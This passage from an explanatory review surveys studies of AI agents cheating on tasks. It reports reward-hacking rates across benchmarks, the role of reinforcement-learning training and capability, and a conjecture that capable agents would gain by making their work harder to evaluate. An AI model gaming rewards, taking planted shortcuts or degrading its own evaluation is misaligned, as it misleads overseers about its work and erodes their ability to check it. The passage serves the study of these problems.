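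Phan and colleagues gave AI agents tasks in which the setting made clear that they should do their own work, and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. Across ten kinds of task, the overall cheating rates of nine current agents ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Explicit instructions not to cheat often lowered the rates substantially but did not eliminate cheating. Because the tasks made shortcuts available, these rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

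*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that agents took them at rates from 20.8 to 76.1 per cent, with five of seven agents above half. Asking the agents to avoid strategies that would not generalise did not reliably help. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much lower rates, from 0 to 13.9 per cent, among 13 mostly older models. The difference does not establish a trend, because the tasks differed as well as the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, advises against combining such rates for this reason. The software that connects a model to its tools can also affect the rate. In Phan and colleagues' tests, the average rate for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent when they replaced Meta's own software with a general-purpose alternative.

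Comparisons within one study are more informative. Thaman tested two DeepSeek models built on the same base model. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited shortcuts in 13.9 per cent of cases, and the other in 0.6 per cent. This fits the idea that training a model to maximise a reward encourages it to game that reward, although the models' later training differed in other ways.

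Capability also seems to matter. Phan and colleagues found that, on matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer of the planted opportunities than newer models did, and took fewer of those they found. Strategic regression treats an agent's ability to change its features as fixed, so a principal can measure it once, but with AI models that measurement may be out of date by the next release.

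Unlike most principals, developers can make shortcuts harder to use without changing the tasks themselves. When Thaman did this, the exploit rate fell by 87.7 per cent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, without reducing the models' success at the tasks. In the model's terms, Thaman changed E, while a university can usually change only θ. But models that had almost never used shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder ones. This may be because, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, cheating becomes more attractive when an hour of honest study earns fewer points.

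More capable models may also behave more like the deliberate agents in the theory. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests must allow for AI systems that understand their situation and reason strategically, and that game theory can help to design such tests. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial proof, that above some level of capability an agent would gain by making its work harder to evaluate. If they are right, improving the evaluation might not be enough, because the agent could weaken it faster than the developer improved it. Strategic regression does not cover this case, because its agents can change their features but not how well the principal observes them.
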